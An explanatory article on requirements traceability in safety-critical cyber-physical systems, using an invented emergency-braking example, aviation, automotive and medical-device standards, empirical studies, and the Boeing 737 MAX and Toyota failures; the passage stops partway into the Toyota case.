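# Tracing requirements to implementation in cyber-physical systems, for audits and for liability after failures

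## What is requirements traceability, and what does it record?

In software and systems engineering, requirements traceability is the practice of recording how requirements, the statements of what a system must do, relate to the work that makes the system meet them. Engineers record which hazard led to each requirement, which piece of software implements it, and which test checked it. By the 1980s, large buyers such as the US Department of Defense were writing traceability into their development standards.

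In cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft, infusion pumps and robots, software senses and controls physical equipment. When one of these systems injures somebody, an investigator has to work out what went wrong, and a regulator or court may have to decide who is responsible. Development records are among the few pieces of evidence they have from before the accident. But a company can have a complete set of records that are wrong, and even accurate records may not establish what caused the accident or who is to blame.

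A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, or must not do, under stated conditions. Without conditions, a tester has nothing to measure in a statement like "brake for pedestrians". An artifact is any item that developers produce, such as a hazard analysis, a requirement, a design, a source file or a test result. A trace link is a recorded association from one artifact, the source, to another, the target. A trace path is a chain of trace links, for instance from a safety goal to a test result.

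*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) defines requirements traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards. Later work still builds on this definition. Tracing forwards follows a requirement from its origin through specification and development to deployment and use, and tracing backwards follows the same path in reverse. An engineer planning a change mostly traces forwards to find the code and tests it may affect, which is called impact analysis. An investigator looking into a car crash traces backwards from what the software did to the requirement behind it, and then to the reason somebody wrote that requirement.

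Gotel and Finkelstein wrote a new definition because the engineers they spoke to did not agree on one. Some defined traceability by its purpose, some by the technique, some by the kinds of information to link, some by the direction of travel. The standards bodies have not quite settled the matter either. Their joint vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), holds four general senses, three under "traceability" and one under "requirements traceability":

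- the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between two products of development, especially where one came before the other;
- a "discernible association" among items such as requirements, system elements and tests;
- the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing";
- the identification and documentation of the path up from a requirement to its source and down to the lower-level requirements that derive from it.

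The choice among these senses matters in an audit, a structured examination by someone other than those who did the work. If a team reconstructs its links in the month after an accident, its product is traceable in the sense that someone can establish a relationship, but if traceability means documentation, the team had none on the day of the accident. The reconstructed links may well be correct, but the people who drew them already knew about the accident.

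### An invented example: automatic emergency braking

The following example is invented, numbers included. A carmaker sells a car with automatic emergency braking, a function that applies the brakes by itself when a collision is near. It buys the software from a supplier. The two companies have produced these artifacts:

- **Hazard H-1.** The car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path.
- **Safety goal SG-1.** At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must stop short of any pedestrian who has been in its path and in view for at least two seconds.
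- **Software requirement SR-12.** When the estimated time to collision with a pedestrian (distance divided by closing speed) falls below 1.4 seconds, the software must request full braking within 150 milliseconds.
- **Software requirement SR-13.** When dirt blocks the camera, the software must warn the driver within two seconds.
- **Code function `decide_brake`.** It compares the time to collision with a threshold and sends the braking request.
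- **Code function `suppress_repeat_brake`.** It ignores any new braking request for three seconds after an earlier one.
- **Test T-31.** An engineer replays recorded sensor data of a pedestrian on a test bench, and times the interval between the moment the software finds its threshold crossed and the moment it requests braking.
- **Result R-31.** Pass, at 118 milliseconds, on software release 4.2.

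A traceability matrix is a table that records how such artifacts relate. The simplest kind is a grid with requirements down the side, tests across the top, and a mark wherever a requirement and a test are linked. In the matrix below, each row is instead a trace path.

| Hazard | Safety goal | Software requirement | Code function | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | SG-1 | SR-12 | `decide_brake` | T-31 | R-31: pass, 118 ms |
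| H-1 | SG-1 | SR-13 | none | none | none |
| none | none | none | `suppress_repeat_brake` | none | none |

NASA's software handbook describes two basic checks for gaps. Tracing down from requirements to design, code and tests ensures that engineers overlook no requirement, and tracing back up ensures that every function has a requirement to justify it.

SR-13 fails the downward check because no code is linked to it. Perhaps nobody wrote the warning, or somebody wrote it but never recorded the link, or it is in another supplier's component. The cell is empty in all three cases, but only the first leaves the driver of a car with a dirty camera without a warning.

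`suppress_repeat_brake` fails the upward check. Perhaps a programmer added it for a sensible reason, to stop the car from braking twice for the same pedestrian. But with this function, the car does not brake for a second pedestrian who steps out two seconds after the first. T-31 came from a requirement, but this function has none, so nobody had a reason to write a test that would expose the problem.

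The row for SR-12 has no gaps, but the code could still be wrong. If the programmer had typed 0.4 seconds where SR-12 has 1.4, the matrix would look the same. T-31 would still pass, because it starts timing at whatever threshold the software uses. NASA expects matrices to make engineers less likely to misread a requirement as they refine it, and a matrix may well do so by prompting someone to open the code and compare it with the requirement. That comparison would find the error, but a filled cell is no evidence that anyone made it.

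The row links SR-12 separately to `decide_brake` and to T-31, but nothing in the table records whether the test ran the version of that function now on the road. Developers deal with this by fixing a baseline, a frozen set of artifact versions that belong together, identified here as release 4.2. If the supplier rewrites `decide_brake` for release 4.3 and nobody repeats T-31, the row will still be full, but R-31 will describe software that the car no longer runs.

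### Where the number came from

The matrix links a hazard to SR-12 but gives no reason for the figure of 1.4 seconds. Suppose the figure came from a meeting where the brake engineers assumed a dry road. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, a pedestrian 1.4 seconds away is 23.3 metres away. The car travels 2.5 metres during the permitted delay of 150 milliseconds, which leaves 20.8 metres for braking. The distance it needs to stop is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 9 metres per second squared, the car needs 15.4 metres and stops about 5 metres short of the pedestrian. On a wet road, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 23.1 metres, so it reaches the pedestrian at about 19 km/h, or slightly faster allowing for the time brake pressure takes to build.

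So the software meets SR-12 and the test result is genuine, but the car violates SG-1 in the rain. An investigator who has only the matrix can redo this arithmetic and see that the number is wrong for a wet road. The investigator could learn why from the minutes of the meeting, which would show whether anyone considered rain, who proposed the dry-road figure, and who accepted it.

Gotel and Finkelstein distinguished traceability before and after the requirements specification. This document collects the agreed requirements and serves as a baseline for later work. Post-specification traceability follows a requirement from that document into design, code and tests. Pre-specification traceability covers the interviews, meetings, older systems and compromises that the requirement came from.

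Their evidence came from a year of work with more than 100 practitioners. They held five focus groups with 37 people at one British company, sent out a questionnaire in two stages (80 copies, then 39 more detailed ones, with return rates of 69% and 85%), conducted follow-up interviews, and reviewed over 100 commercial tools and research products. Most of the problems that people blamed on poor traceability came from the pre-specification side, while the existing tools mainly served the post-specification side. These findings rest on practitioners' own accounts of where traceability was lacking, and they don't measure how often a missing origin contributed to a failure. *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (2024) suggests the imbalance has lasted, at least in research. It covers 77 articles from three decades and still describes the subject as much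 less studied than its post-specification counterpart.

Gotel and Finkelstein thought that formal development, in which a tool automatically turns the specification into a running program, could eliminate the problems of post-specification traceability. In the braking example, such a tool would prevent the mistyped 0.4, but it would also copy the dry-road assumption from the specification into every car.

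Gotel and Finkelstein attributed the problem's persistence to a conflict between the people who must write the records and the people who later need them. The writers see the work as optional, get little benefit from it, and lose interest in where requirements came from once the specification is signed. The users cannot say in advance what they will want to know. An accident investigator is an extreme example, arriving years later with a question about wet roads that no one at the meeting expected. Gotel and Finkelstein also warned that writing something down does not make it traceable, and that even well-structured information may be out of date.

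### Provenance, traceability, accountability and liability

People often confuse four concepts in this area. Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from and how it was made. Traceability concerns how artifacts relate to one another. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain its conduct to another and can face consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation for harm. Even the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary mixes provenance with traceability, since it defines "traceable" as "having components whose origin can be determined".

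In the braking example, `suppress_repeat_brake` has detailed provenance but no traceability. The supplier's version-control system, which logs every change to the source files, shows who wrote the function, on what day, and which release first contained it, but no link connects the function to a requirement.

SR-12 has trace links all the way from hazard to test result, but there may still be nobody accountable for the 1.4-second figure. Suppose the contract between the carmaker and the supplier doesn't specify who had to justify it. The carmaker can point out that the supplier proposed the figure, and the supplier can point out that the carmaker approved the document.

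Now suppose a car strikes a pedestrian who ran out from behind a parked van half a second earlier, and the safety regulator requires the carmaker to explain. The carmaker shows from its records that the pedestrian was in view for far less than the two seconds in SG-1, and that no braking system could have stopped the car in the distance available. The carmaker has been fully accountable, but under many liability rules it would owe the family nothing.

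Chopra and Singh (2014), in *The Thing Itself Speaks*, argue that traceability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability". A patient whose records leak can hold the hospital to account without knowing which nurse leaked them, and a customer can hold a network provider to account for an outage caused by an outside attacker. They separate accountability from blame, since asking someone for an explanation does not mean finding them at fault. By traceability they mean tracing actions to the people who did them, which is narrower than tracing requirements, but the argument still applies because a link from SR-12 to `decide_brake` does not show who owes an explanation. In practice, though, accountability may still need records. Chopra and Singh say that accountability is meaningless if the party owed an explanation cannot observe the thing at issue, and give the example of a firm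 that must be able to produce the details of its software tests on demand. A pedestrian cannot notice a threshold inside a braking controller the way a patient can notice a leak, so someone has to produce the documents.

Researchers disagree about what can be accountable. Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat accountability as a property of the system, which should produce evidence that an investigator can understand. Chopra and Singh think it makes little sense to call software accountable, and that only a person or an organisation can be. The two positions are closer than they look, because Kacianka and Pretschner want the evidence in order to find the person or institution behind the machine. Like Chopra and Singh, they also deny that having to explain an accident automatically makes anyone legally liable. The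 definition above follows Chopra and Singh, and reserves "traceability" and "provenance" for the evidence.

Traceability matters more when software moves heavy objects. An office program that miscalculates an invoice can usually run again on corrected data, but Kacianka and Pretschner point out that nobody can return a cyber-physical system and its surroundings to the last good state. They add that no one can test such systems completely, because they work alongside others that their designers did not know about. Several companies also usually contribute to one product. When Kacianka and Pretschner modelled a crash based on the one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, they had to assign the sensors and driving software to Uber and the chassis to Volvo, and include a safety driver who could intervene. The circumstances of a failure may also never recur. In the braking example, they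 might be a wet road at dusk, a half-dirty camera and a second pedestrian two seconds behind the first. An engineer can rerun release 4.2 on a bench many times, but only with the sensor data that somebody kept.

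## What do safety standards require to be traced, and do projects comply?

Safety standards make trace records compulsory, at least on paper, in aviation, car manufacturing and medical devices, whereas the practitioners in Gotel and Finkelstein's study saw them as optional. *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015) gives two reasons for these rules. Good traces are an indirect sign that a team worked carefully, and direct evidence that it examined particular hazards and built something to deal with each one. An investigator looking for the cause of a crash needs the direct evidence, which a company may lack even if its trace matrix is tidy.

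The main standards are not laws. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C, the aviation standard, as one way to show that airborne software meets the agency's rules, but manufacturers may propose another. ISO 26262, for cars, is a voluntary standard that carmakers often write into their contracts with suppliers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its software guidance as recommendations, but a device maker that ignores them can expect questions from the FDA before the device reaches the market.

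### Aircraft: no code without a requirement

RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, published the software standard DO-178C in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It replaced DO-178B, from 1992. Under DO-178C, engineers first give each piece of software a level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have. A failure of level A software could contribute to the loss of the aircraft, while a failure of level E software has no effect on safety.

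Developers then write requirements in two layers. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. They must keep two-way links between the system's requirements and the high-level ones, between the high-level and low-level ones, and between the low-level ones and the source code. They also link requirements to test cases, test cases to the procedures for running them, and procedures to results. At level D, the second lowest, they need to trace only as far as the high-level requirements.

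In the braking example, `suppress_repeat_brake` failed the upward check, which traces source code back to requirements. The programmer could not fix this by linking the function to SR-12, because SR-12 contains nothing about ignoring requests. Under DO-178C, the function would need a derived requirement, meaning one that has no parent in the layer above or that adds behaviour beyond what that layer specifies. Developers must pass derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, so a safety engineer would have read "ignore any new braking request for three seconds" and might well have thought of the second pedestrian.

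DO-178C has another safeguard in case nobody notices the missing link. Developers write tests from the requirements alone and measure which code the tests execute. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also exercise every outcome of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. Code that the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody requested. T-31 presents the car with only one pedestrian, so the lines that discard a second braking request would never run, and someone would have to explain them.

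Level A also has a rule about object code, the instructions that the processor runs. A compiler translates source code into object code and may add instructions of its own, for instance to check that a program stays within its memory. Developers must separately verify any object code that they cannot trace to a statement in the source. Without this rule, a complete chain from hazard to source code could still leave out part of what the aircraft runs.

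### Cars: from the safety goal down

In 2018, the second edition of ISO 26262 replaced the first, from 2011. Its chain of links starts from a hazard analysis, in which engineers rate each dangerous situation by how badly it could hurt someone, how often it arises and how well a driver could control it. They set a safety goal for each hazard. The ratings determine how strict the later work must be, from A to D, with D the strictest (the reverse of the aviation scale).

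Engineers derive functional safety requirements from the safety goal, technical requirements from those, and then separate requirements for hardware and software. The invented matrix links SG-1 directly to SR-12, but a carmaker following ISO 26262 would have two more layers between them. Developers must record each safety requirement's source in the layer above, the requirements or design that implement it in the layer below, and the activity that verified it.

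This rule starts from the safety requirements, whereas DO-178C also requires developers to trace the code back to requirements. A carmaker could therefore trace every safety requirement and still have no explanation for `suppress_repeat_brake`. However, ISO 26262 also includes measurements of how much code the tests execute, and these could expose the function.

The extra layers might help reveal the dry-road assumption. Someone would have to turn "stop short of any pedestrian" into a technical requirement for stopping distance, which is hard to do without considering the road surface. But if nobody considers it, the links from SR-12 up to SG-1 still satisfy the rule, even with a threshold that fails in the rain.

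### Medical devices: recording the expected cause

Makers of medical device software mostly follow IEC 62304, a 2006 standard amended in 2015. It defines three classes of software, from A, which cannot contribute to harm, to C, which could contribute to death or serious injury. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must document a chain from a hazardous situation to the software item involved, then to the specific software cause, the measure that controls the risk, and the check that the measure works.

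For an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein, the hazardous situation might be that the patient receives the drug too fast. The software item would be the module that calculates the flow rate, the cause could be a confusion of units, the control could be a limit on the rate, and the check could be a test that enters an absurdly high dose. If a pump later overdoses a patient, an investigator can look up whether the manufacturer had foreseen the cause. If it had, the control either failed or was missing. The braking matrix has no column for expected causes, so an investigator couldn't use it to find this out.

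The FDA's 2005 guidance on software in medical devices listed a traceability analysis among the documents to submit. The analysis linked requirements, designs and tests, and connected each hazard to the implementation and testing of its remedy. The guidance that replaced it in June 2023 no longer lists the analysis as a separate document, but the agency expects manufacturers to organise their requirements so that reviewers can follow them to the risk file and the tests. In *Three steps for traceability in medical device software development quality and compliance*, Jones (2023) writes that as a software reviewer at the FDA, he looked for enough evidence to justify the claim that a device worked as intended, safely and effectively.

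Small manufacturers may struggle to meet these requirements. At a seminar described by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, Gilbert Regan of Dundalk Institute of Technology said that device makers must satisfy several standards with different traceability requirements. Many of them are very small companies that have little experience of tracing and are unsure what to trace or how.

### What projects delivered

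In *Mind the Gap* (2014), Rempel, Mäder, Kuschke and Cleland-Huang checked how far projects met such rules. They turned each guideline into a formal model, a diagram of the kinds of artifact a project should have and the trace paths that should connect them. DO-178B required 8 such paths, the software part of ISO 26262 required 4, and the FDA guide required 10. The ISO 26262 count is low partly because other parts of the standard contain further rules on tracing. They then collected the artifacts and links of seven projects, compared them with the models, and looked for ten types of problem, including missing paths, missing links, redundant links and inconsistencies.

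None of the seven projects fully conformed to its guideline. In Gene-Auto, a program that turns engineers' diagrams of a control system into code, 80% of the links were missing.

That figure looks alarming for a tool meant for avionics. Andres Toom, one of its developers, explained it at the seminar that Cleland-Huang and colleagues documented. He said that Gene-Auto had ended as a fairly mature prototype. Its requirements kept changing as the team learned what the tool had to do, so the team saw little use in rigorous links at every level and did not explicitly trace source code and test cases to requirements. Toom also thought there was minimal risk of the software departing from its high-level requirements, because the design was so clear. This is a developer's opinion of his own project, and traces are supposed to let outsiders check such opinions. His team changed its practice for the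 successor, QGen. The developers write QGen's detailed requirements as notes in the same files that declare the program's public functions, so it is easy to see whether each function has one.

Seven projects are a small sample, and most of them were open-source. Volunteers and researchers don't have to satisfy a certifier, and they may have had documents they never published, so the study may have counted some existing links as missing. A single missing path also ruled out full conformity, so some projects may have had fairly good records even though none of the seven fully conformed. Still, experienced researchers with access to the public files could not assemble the required traces for any of the projects.

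*Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) gives better evidence about industry. It evaluated the traceability information in ten submissions that manufacturers made to the FDA. The manufacturers wanted approval, so they had good reason to include their best records. According to the summary by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, every submission showed some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all had serious deficiencies. Whole paths were missing, individual links were missing or redundant, and some links joined items at an unhelpful level of detail, such as a whole chapter of requirements to a whole program. These problems made it very difficult to work out why a given link was there.

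Mäder and colleagues concluded that traces should create confidence in a product's integrity, but weak ones cast doubt on it. Ten submissions are too few to estimate how common the problem was among all manufacturers, and the review predates the 2023 guidance by a decade. The review also doesn't establish that any of the devices were unsafe, since a link may be missing only because nobody recorded it.

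### Why the gap persists

Jane Cleland-Huang, who worked on both studies, partly blames the certifying bodies. In her talk, included in the report by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, she argued that the rules require paths between almost every pair of artifact types and give only weak reasons for each. Developers don't understand why they need so many links, so they deliver only some. Certifiers tend to accept the partial set, so developers learn that they can do the same next time.

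If she is right, a certificate or an approval is poor evidence that complete traces exist. An investigator should expect gaps in the file of an approved device, and cannot assume that the manufacturer overlooked a hazard because it is unlinked. The developers also chose which links to leave out, and the file won't necessarily show whether they dropped the pointless ones or the ones that took the most work to establish.

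Tracing late also makes the records worse. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes tracing in practice as ad hoc, rarely planned and often added as an afterthought. People make mistakes that often go undetected. Shiva Nejati of the University of Luxembourg, who had observed certification work, reported at the same seminar as Toom that the links between safety requirements and design often lack the detail certifiers need for inspections. Suppliers then have to fill in the gaps late in the process, which can be very expensive and still produce unsatisfactory links. Links added at that stage record an engineer's reconstruction of the design, which may differ from what the designer intended.

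The conflict of interest that Gotel and Finkelstein described between people who write records and people who use them also seems to persist. In *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues used a literature review and interviews with ten practitioners to study links from requirements back to their origins. They identified 13 uses for these links, such as finding the person who can explain a requirement or recalling why someone made a decision. Yet they found that people who worked with requirements were often unclear about the benefits, and that many considered the effort too high. In the interviews, consultants saw more uses than people who worked inside a project. The researchers suggest this is because companies usually call in consultants after something has gone wrong, and the consultants then have to trace requirements to find their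 way around. Accident investigators also arrive after something has gone wrong and have to find their way around the project.

Cleland-Huang suggested concentrating on the links that connect hazards, claims about safety and the evidence for those claims. This is the structure of a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A smaller set of links with a clear purpose would probably be better maintained. But if an accident involved a link that nobody had considered relevant to safety, that link would be missing. `suppress_repeat_brake` is a plausible example, since its author saw it as a matter of comfort.

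### Do traces help the people who build the software?

Developers would have more reason to keep traces if the links made their own work easier. Nobody had tested whether they do until Mäder and Egyed's *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?* (2015), a controlled experiment in which 71 people carried out maintenance tasks on two existing programs. Each person had trace links for only half of the tasks. Participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would reflect problem-solving rather than programming skill.

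Antony gives more details of Mäder and Egyed's experiment in *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*, an article for a company that sells traceability tools. The programs were GanttProject, for planning projects, and iTrust, for medical records, with four tasks on each. Links appeared in a separate window, and clicking on one opened the file and highlighted the relevant part. Across 461 completed tasks, participants took an average of 889 seconds without links and 678 with them, a saving of 24%. They solved 50% of the tasks correctly without links and 74% with them. Mäder and Egyed describe this rise of 24 percentage points as about 50% more correct solutions, which is accurate as a ratio (74 divided by 50 is 1.48). An earlier report on the experiment, *Assessing the effect of requirements traceability for software maintenance* (Mäder and Egyed, 2012), had 52 participants and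 found a 21% gain in speed and 60% more correct solutions.

The effect is large, and because the same people worked both with and without links, differences in skill are unlikely to explain it. The GanttProject tasks came from real bug reports, so participants had to trace a symptom to the code behind it, much as an investigator does with a car that failed to brake. But the researchers supplied the links, so the experiment measures the benefit of good traces without weighing it against the months of effort that creating and updating them can take. One participant still commented that "sometimes traces confused me" and wished they came with comments, a problem similar to that of the FDA submissions whose links had no apparent rationale.

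It is also uncertain how well such results carry over to large companies. Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with 49 professional developers on marking which parts of the source code belong to which feature. They noted that earlier studies of this practice had usually relied on small numbers of students. An aircraft or a car also has far more software than GanttProject, from many suppliers, and its faults may involve sensors and brakes as well as code.

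In *Preventing Defects* (2017), Rempel and Mäder studied 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects and considered four activities in which developers use traces while implementing requirements. For each component, they measured how completely the existing links supported each activity and compared the result with the number of defects found in that component. For three of the four activities, components with more complete links had significantly fewer defects. In an early summary of this work for Cleland-Huang and colleagues, Mäder said that traceability "significantly affects the defect rate".

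"Affects" is too strong for a correlation. A careful team is likely to record its links and also to review and test its code well, so it would have fewer defects even if the links did nothing. Defects might also cause missing links, because developers rushing to repair a component that keeps failing may skip the paperwork. Statistical controls can adjust for differences that researchers measure, such as component size, but not for unmeasured ones, such as how careful a team is. The experiment makes it more plausible that links help, but it can't show how much of the difference between the 24 projects is due to them.

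Defects are also hard to count, because researchers often have to match bug reports to code through links that the developers left. *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) cites earlier work by Bird and colleagues, who found that more severe bugs were less likely to be linked to source code. A study that depends on such links could miss a disproportionate number of the worst failures, which are of most interest in a safety-critical system.

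The correlation may also weaken as automation spreads. Rempel and Mäder measured completeness in projects where people had mostly entered the links themselves. AI can now produce traceability matrices and safety cases that are structurally complete and use the right terms, according to a notice accompanying Antony's article for another article of his. A team that generates its matrix this way can have complete traces without doing any of the checking that used to go with them. Completeness would then be a much weaker sign of good practice for a certifier.

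### A company that managed without

*When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) provides the best counterexample to the idea that large software projects need traces. The researchers worked with a telecommunications company that had thousands of developers and millions of lines of code. The company's testers suspected that their effort on quality was out of proportion to the quality users saw. To find where this happened, the researchers needed to know which tests belonged to which requirement. They had assumed the company recorded this, but it did not.

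The researchers then tried to trace requirements to tests indirectly. The company linked its requirements to issue reports, the records of defects found before release. The researchers hoped to get from each issue report to the code change that fixed it, and from the changed code to the tests that exercised it. But only about 10% of issue reports named a code change. Developers were also supposed to fill in a template with each change, including the number of any issue it fixed, but an automated search of these messages found few such numbers. The researchers read 50 messages at random and found that most had been filled in by automatic tools or by developers tidying up code. They had to stop the project before they could test any solution.

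The company nevertheless kept delivering complex software on time and to satisfied customers. Its staff coordinated in other ways, such as through clear boundaries between components and teams that knew their own part well. Fucci and colleagues therefore conclude that the academic literature may have overstated the need for traceability, at least for understanding how a system fits together. They still recommend linking requirements to tests, and suggest that companies be selective about other links and maintain them like any other product of development.

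This evidence comes from one company, which made charging systems and mobile payment services, where a failure can cost a lot of money but seldom injures anyone. The case suggests why managers in other industries might doubt the value of a complete traceability matrix when their own engineers work without one. It doesn't justify dropping the links that IEC 62304 requires between a drug overdose and the measure that prevents it.

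For someone investigating a failure, though, the researchers' experience is more informative than the company's success. They could not establish which tests had checked which requirement, even though they had access to the requirements, source code, test results and issue reports. They could also question the staff, and one of them spent about 20 hours a month at the company's offices until the pandemic. Nobody was facing a lawsuit at the time.

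## What did the records show after real failures?

Investigators of fatal accidents often work from records as patchy as those that defeated Fucci and colleagues, sometimes while the manufacturer is defending itself in court. In each of the four cases below, investigators had to find out what the developers required or assumed, and what they then built. The records were enough to answer some of these questions, but people still dispute what caused the harm or who should pay for it.

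### Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment that stopped at Revision C

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both flights a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when it should not have. MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It responds to a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

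The fullest account of the paperwork is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up the review after the second crash, with FAA staff who had not worked on certifying the aircraft and members from NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Boeing cooperated, although export controls and the rules of accident investigations kept some information from the team. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and they blame both Boeing and the FAA.

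Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling rules. Test flights then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too. The original version activated only when there was both a high angle of attack and a force well above normal gravity, as in a tight turn. In the extended version, a high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it, even in ordinary flight. The furthest it could move the stabilizer in one activation also grew, from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

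This made an old assumption about pilots much more important. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. The original version would have stopped by itself at its 0.6-degree limit after about two seconds. The extended version could continue for about nine seconds, so a pilot who took longer than four seconds to respond would face a much larger movement.

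The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The reviewers found no study supporting these figures. The three-second reaction time dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which fault to expect. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. The four-second figure depended on conditions that would not always hold, as did the dry-road figure in the braking example.

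Boeing kept the requirements for MCAS in lettered revisions. The table lists these revisions alongside the safety analyses that the Joint Authorities Technical Review could find.

| Revision | What it contained | Documented safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| C | High-speed values only | Failure analysis and system safety assessment |
| D | Low-speed values, added during flight tests | None found |
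| E | The requirements for the software that the FAA certified | None found |

The safety assessment for MCAS covered a version that no airline ever flew, much as R-31 and release 4.3 were mismatched in the braking example. An auditor who checked only that an assessment existed would have missed this mismatch.

Boeing left the assessment unchanged when it added low speeds because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. The absence of a document therefore doesn't mean that nobody considered the change. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to a balanced state after each. Both judgements depended on how pilots would behave with a wrong sensor reading and several warnings at once. If Boeing had recorded them next to the changed requirements, somebody outside the design team could have challenged them.

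Boeing recorded its assumptions in documents called coordination sheets, separate from the database that held many of its requirements. The reviewers saw no obvious way for engineers to check that an assumption still held after a design change. They also found requirements that nobody could trace, and notes in the database that read like requirements but had not been marked for verification.

Even the analysis that Boeing did document contained a questionable step. Boeing classed one MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range at the time, so the system itself could fail as often as one time in ten thousand and still meet the limit. The reviewers thought the FAA guidance behind the one-in-a-thousand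 figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for this kind of calculation. A trace link could lead an auditor to the calculation, but the auditor would need to know the guidance well to object to the calculation.

The rules for modifying an approved aircraft require the manufacturer to assess whatever it changes and whatever the change affects. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the assessment even though MCAS depended on them. An impact analysis that only follows links forwards from a change would miss the same kind of dependency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the rules, which would require engineers to also assess a new function's inputs.

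Boeing had separately analysed angle-of-attack failures, but only the worst combination, in which one sensor fails completely while the other gives a false reading. It already considered that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it introduced MCAS. It never examined what MCAS would do if just one sensor gave a false reading, a less extreme but more likely failure.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

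At least some FAA staff had some knowledge of MCAS. Broderick reported in *JATR*, an article for Aviation Week, that the agency knew first-hand of critical changes to the system, but that experts who might have examined them more closely were left out because of Boeing's poor paperwork. The reviewers more cautiously described the FAA as "not completely unaware" of MCAS, and noted that some of its staff may have attended briefings whose contents they, the reviewers, never saw.

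The documents that the FAA's technical staff received were less informative. Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. Many of the documents were revisions of ones for the previous 737 model, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Hazard information reached the FAA too late to influence the design, and only as a summary without the important assumptions. Around early 2016, Boeing removed MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews without a formal process to ensure that every discipline agreed. The FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of the function.

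So an employee who had attended a briefing could truthfully say that the FAA knew about the change, even though a specialist who had read only the documents had not been told. Who received which information, and when, matters for accountability. A record of the briefings and a single up-to-date description of MCAS would both have helped with this.

The aircraft's compliance with the rules also remained in dispute. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the aircraft complied, and argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the rules inadequate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the documentation so extensive and fragmented that it was hard to assess whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

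Better documents might not have prevented the crashes. The reviewers believed that technical staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a formal analysis of this new way of using the stabilizer. They thought the analysis would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. But they also reported a perception that Boeing's hazard assessments described settled designs instead of shaping them, so an updated assessment might have repeated the assumption that pilots would cope. The FAA office overseeing Boeing also had only 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the agency's behalf, so a long time might still have passed before an expert read a correct document.

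### Toyota: poor software and an unexplained crash

On 20 September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in her 2005 Toyota Camry when, by her account, the car would not slow down. It crashed, injuring her badly and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The relevant requirement is that the throttle, which controls engine power, must close when the driver releases the accelerator. At trial in 2013, Bookout and Schwarz's family argued that Toyota's software had failed to meet this requirement, while Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

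NASA had already examined the same kind of software. In 2010, after many complaints of Toyotas accelerating by themselves, the US car safety regulator asked NASA's engineers for help. They studied the 2005 Camry's electronic throttle system, including its more than 280,000 lines of source code. They reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous cases, but added that this did not prove such a failure was impossible. NASA had no money at stake, but it was working for a regulator that was being criticized for how it had handled the complaints.

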